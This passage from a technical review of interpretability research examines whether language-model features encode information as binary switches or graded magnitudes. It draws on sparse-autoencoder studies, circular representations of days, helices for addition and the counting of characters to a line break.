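They also changed what the model wrote about by finding codes that were active throughout passages on a topic and switching them on while the model generated text. In each affected attention head, they replaced either one or all eight of the active codes with the topic's code. Without intervention, 7.5% of the generated texts mentioned football. Replacing one code raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. Eight copies of a code add up to a vector eight times as long as one copy, so the number of copies acts as a magnitude.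 Some of the increase may also come from removing the codes for other topics.

### How many bits a feature's value is worth

Binary autoencoders and codebooks fix the number of levels in advance. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead ask how much precision is worth keeping. They treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who has its decoder, and look for the shortest message that allows a good enough reconstruction. If k of D features are on and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

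k(B + log₂ D) bits.

In their GPT-2 example, the 1,405 bits that describe 65 graded features could identify 96 features without giving their values. Binary features would therefore give a shorter description only if fewer than 96 of them could replace the 65 graded ones.

To find the right precision, Ayonrinde and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable loss.
2. Train several autoencoders that stay within it.
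3. Round each autoencoder's feature values more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the limit.
4. Calculate the entropy of the rounded values.
5. Choose the autoencoder with the shortest description.

The entropy in the fourth step depends on how often each feature is on. Suppose a feature has 16 equally likely levels when it is on. If it is on for 1% of tokens, its on/off state has an entropy of 0.08 bits per token and its magnitude adds 0.04 bits. If it is on for half of all tokens, its on/off state has an entropy of 1 bit per token and its magnitude adds 2 bits. Magnitude therefore makes up most of the total entropy for frequent features but less than half for rare ones.

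Ayonrinde and colleagues tested autoencoders on handwritten digits and found that they could round values to about 5 bits, or 32 levels. This raised the average squared error by only about 0.0001, compared with a limit of 0.0150. But they trained the autoencoders on the images themselves, so the 5 bits are the precision needed to reconstruct a digit. For a language model, they suggest that the limit could apply to next-token loss instead of reconstruction error. Of the two, only next-token loss measures how much precision the model uses.

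Different features may also need different numbers of bits. Suppose one feature's on-values have a standard deviation of 0.05 and another's have one of 0.5. Replacing the first feature's on-values with their mean causes an average squared error of 0.0025. If the second feature's on-values follow a Gaussian, it needs 16 levels to get its error that low. A sensible allocation would therefore make the first feature binary and give the second 4 bits. Choosing the bits by their effect on the next-token loss would also account for how sensitive the model is to each feature. This would show which features are effectively binary and which are graded, instead of giving one answer for the whole layer.

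### Binarising an autoencoder that already exists

The most direct test, without changing the autoencoder or the language model, would be to binarise the feature values, pass the reconstruction to the rest of the model and measure the next-token loss. The right comparison is with the loss from the ordinary reconstruction, because the autoencoder introduces errors of its own. If the loss is 3.00 with the original activations, 3.10 with the ordinary reconstruction and 3.16 with the binarised one, then binarising accounts for 0.06 of the 0.16 increase.

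None of the studies above reports this test on a language model. The closest case is *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025), which Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose describe. Its method keeps the strongest features at each token, sums each feature's values over the whole text and sets each total to on or off using a threshold of 1. A separate classifier then labels the text from these binary features. The language model never receives them, so the method can only show what information they contain. Because the method sums the values before applying the threshold, several weak activations can count as much as one strong one.

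Still, the binary transcoders give some indication of the direct test's likely result. Replacing a transcoder's values with their averages turns it into a binary transcoder, since each average can be absorbed into the length of the feature's vector. Training a binary transcoder from the start searches over all such solutions. So unless that training fell well short of the best solution, binarising an existing transcoder with the same number of active features should give a reconstruction error at least as large as the one Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose measured.

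## Cases where the exact value is used

Binary autoencoders reconstruct a language model's activations less accurately than graded ones, but the model may not need the detail they lose. Better evidence for a graded code comes from experiments that change how active a feature is, without changing which features are on, and test whether the output changes.

### Word order stored as relative size

The clearest example is a toy transformer that has to copy two tokens in the right order after compressing them into one vector. *Order by Scale* reports that a transformer made only of attention layers can do this with a weighted sum, in which the relative weights of the two tokens give their order. With made-up weights, "red, blue" might become

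0.7 × red + 0.3 × blue,

while "blue, red" becomes 0.3 × red + 0.7 × blue. Both features are on in both cases, so the on/off pattern contains no information about order. Replacing each value with its mean of 0.5 would make the two vectors identical.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model of this kind. In one autoencoder, the value of a single feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the highly correlated feature reversed the order of 49.8% of all outputs, and of 77.8% of the outputs for which it was active. Scaling has no effect when the feature's value is zero, so the feature must have been active for about 64% of inputs, and something else must encode the order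 for the rest.

This result rules out a code that depends only on which features are above zero. But two tokens have only two possible orders, so later layers may depend only on which weight is larger. In that case, a threshold between the typical values for the two orders might work, even though a threshold at zero fails. One could test this by restricting the feature to two nonzero values and checking whether the model still gets the order right.

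It is also unclear how common this mechanism is. The task is artificial, and *Order by Scale* leaves looking for the mechanism in language models to future work. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* found a different solution in another small transformer, which had to retrieve facts about entities. Its first layer gave each fact an address that was roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, and its second layer looked for the matching address.

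Recurrent networks can also store order in magnitudes. Suppose each sound in a word is stored at 80% of the magnitude of the one before. Then "cat" and "act", which have the same three sounds, activate the same features at different magnitudes. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) found such shrinking magnitudes in a recurrent network trained on natural words. However, the vectors also rotated with position, and a description that included the rotation was more accurate than one based on magnitude alone.

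### Circles for days and months

Language models represent some quantities as curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B place the days of the week around a circle. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day a is near the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

To test whether the models use this circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set all other directions to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer then scored an average of 2.58 higher than the original. The same method worked for months of the year. GPT-2 has such circles too,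 but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

Binarising the two coordinates would destroy this code, because their signs can distinguish only four groups of days. But the test doesn't show that the model needs the exact angle. The intervention put every activation on one of seven ideal points, removing any variation around them, and still worked nearly as well as real activations, so seven points seem to be enough for this task.

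Activations can fall between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. They plotted these positions but didn't test whether the model uses them.

A newer experiment moves activations through the space between days. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's probability passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally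 produces:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This is good evidence that the arrangement of the answers matters, but weaker evidence for a graded code, because a path that visits Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday would produce those days in order even if the model had only seven levels. The change between neighbouring days is a better test. The probability shifted steadily there, as one would expect from a graded code, but Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the results over 16 prompts, and the average would also look smooth if each prompt had switched abruptly at a slightly different point.

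The mean of a distribution is a better test case because it has no natural categories. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how a language model represents the normal distribution it predicts for a series of numbers. Moving the activations along a fitted curve, from a mean of 300 towards 500, shifted the predicted mean and kept the standard deviation near 100. Moving them in a straight line made the prediction much more spread out when its mean reached 500.

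### Helices for addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. It describes the activation for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, and plotting these points against a gives a helix.

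Their causal test starts with a problem such as 23 + 5. They replaced the activation for 23 with the one that the helix formula gives for 41, and measured how much the score for 46 rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average results were:

| What replaces the activation | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| helix | 7.21 |
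| circles only | 6.83 |
| nine directions that capture the most variance | 6.13 |
| polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix reproduced 86% of the effect of a real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

The circles differ in how many values they distinguish. The circle with T = 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so this part of the code is binary. The circle with T = 10 has ten points, one for each final digit. On the circle with T = 100, consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart, but numbers that differ by ten are 36° apart, the same angle that separates consecutive digits on the T = 10 circle. The model can therefore combine a few coarse readings instead of relying on a single very fine one.

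Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this protects against noise. To check, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and used it to add numbers. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.997, but for sums below 100 it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. This is because an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99. Adding two such numbers gives a typical error of about 2.2, and if the errors are normally distributed, the sum is within 0.5 of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

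GPT-J's mistakes are also what one would expect from several coarse readings. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28%. Changing a number by ten leaves its position on the three smaller circles unchanged.

As with the days, the successful replacements put each number on an ideal point. They show that two levels per coordinate are too few, but not that the model uses differences finer than whole numbers. The helix is also incomplete for some tasks. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, the nine directions of greatest variance raised it by 6.65, and real activations raised it by 7.86.

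### Counting characters to the end of a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last break, from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of its variation.

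Removing those six directions raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the prompt had a 50-character limit and 42 characters already on the line, so the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break, even when the replacement changed only the six directions.

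The model then compares the count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when the end of the line is near. A single head would respond almost equally with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads that respond most at different distances.

This calculation depends on a graded quantity, but not a very precise one. Classifiers that estimated the count after an early layer were typically off by five characters. If that error were Gaussian noise, the limit from Wang and colleagues given earlier would allow at most about 3 bits, or eight distinguishable levels, over a range of 150 characters, compared with two levels for a binary switch.

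### Many units that cover one range

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through features from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten features responded to the count, each over part of its range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative values show where the count falls between them, even though each feature looks like an on/off detector.

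In a simplified version, ten features have their peaks 15 characters apart. Each one rises in a straight line from 0 at the previous peak to 1 at its own, then falls back to 0 at the next. At 42 characters, the feature with its peak at 30 has a value of 0.2 and the one with its peak at 45 has a value of 0.8. The average of the peaks, weighted by these values, is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 45 = 42.

The on/off pattern alone narrows the count only to between 30 and 45, so this is a mixed code. If an experimenter resamples the two magnitudes, the weighted average becomes a random number in that range. If the experimenter instead swapped in the features for a distant part of the line, the count would move by the full distance.

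The damage from resampling therefore depends on the next word. With 42 characters on the line and a limit of 50, "tin" still fits whatever the resampled count is. But "aluminum" and the space before it take nine characters, so any count of 41 or less would make the word seem to fit. An experimenter who averages the loss over ordinary text could easily miss the damage, because most tokens aren't line breaks.

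The number of features matters too. In the simplified version, the typical errors in the count over a 150-character line are:

| Features | After binarising | After resampling magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 characters | 5.6 characters |
| 30 | 1.4 characters | 1.9 characters |
| 150 | 0.3 characters | 0.4 characters |

With 150 features, resampling has almost no effect, so every unit counts as binary under this test. The population still represents a graded quantity, as staggered thresholds do. Unlike a set of unrelated switches, it changes the output only slightly when the pattern moves along by one feature. A resampling test can't detect this, so the experimenter has to replace patterns with neighbouring ones and check whether the output changes gradually.

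The division into features may come partly from the autoencoders, which can cut a continuous quantity into pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that some features for years respond to the decade and others to the final digit, switching on once every ten years. The autoencoders used more features than the shape of the curve required, and several overlapped. But the attention heads that detect the end of the line in Claude 3.5 Haiku are part of the model itself, and they also respond most at different distances.

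On/off states can still help researchers find a graded quantity. The same study reduced each feature in Llama to on or off, then fitted a model of which features tend to occur together and which exclude each other, allowing for how often each one is on. The model's results grouped the features for days, colours and temperature more clearly than correlations between the features' magnitudes did.

Not every ordered quantity is represented by a curve covered by local features. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in Gemma and Qwen models. They found such curves only where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Removing the directions of the curve greatly reduced probe accuracy, which shows where the information is but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

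### Autoencoders that separate presence from amount

Gated autoencoders, described earlier, decide separately whether a feature is present and how large it is. A JumpReLU autoencoder does something similar with a learned threshold θ for each feature. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it, a pre-activation z becomes

f = z if z is at least θ, and 0 otherwise.

With θ = 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 stays 0.6, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias would shrink the values it keeps.

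Both designs suit a mixed code, but they can also describe a binary or a graded one. If a feature's active values are all nearly equal, the feature is close to binary. If many values lie just above θ, the threshold probably cuts through a continuous range. In the character-counting example, a threshold of 0.2 would turn the gradual start of each feature into a jump and make the feature look more binary than it is. An accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to identify the code. Resampling the values above θ would test whether the model uses their exact sizes.

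### A proposal for separate identity and integration codes

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes a different division, in which the same neurons represent both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" leads to joy when it occurs with "birthday" and to anxiety when it occurs with "diagnosis".

Claflin tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B by adding a second component to a sparse autoencoder. The component uses the feature values (f₁, f₂, ...) to predict what the autoencoder leaves out. It combines a weighted sum of the values with a weighted sum of their pairwise products, such as f₁f₂. Training the autoencoder and this component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162.

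Most of the benefit came from the weighted sum, which on its own reduced the error in the model's predictions by 50.9%. The products alone reduced it by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%. An ordinary autoencoder also reconstructs activations with a weighted sum of features, so this part of the gain is weak evidence for a separate code. The products are more relevant, but they don't require graded values, because if f₁ and f₂ are 0 or 1, their product is the AND of the two.

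Claflin also changed one of the learned combinations and measured the effect on formal and emotional words. The effect on emotional words depended on how formal they were (p = 0.027), which is consistent with a role in combining the two properties. But this was one combination out of 7,500, chosen because it responded most strongly to the test sentences. The study also reports that the features form two groups, but the groups differ in the lengths of their weight vectors, so they don't show whether there is a gap between near-zero and large activations.

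The proposal is thus compatible with binary, graded and mixed codes. The toy word-order model is a more direct example of the same units encoding both identity and relation. The active features identify the two tokens, and the relative sizes of their activations give the order.
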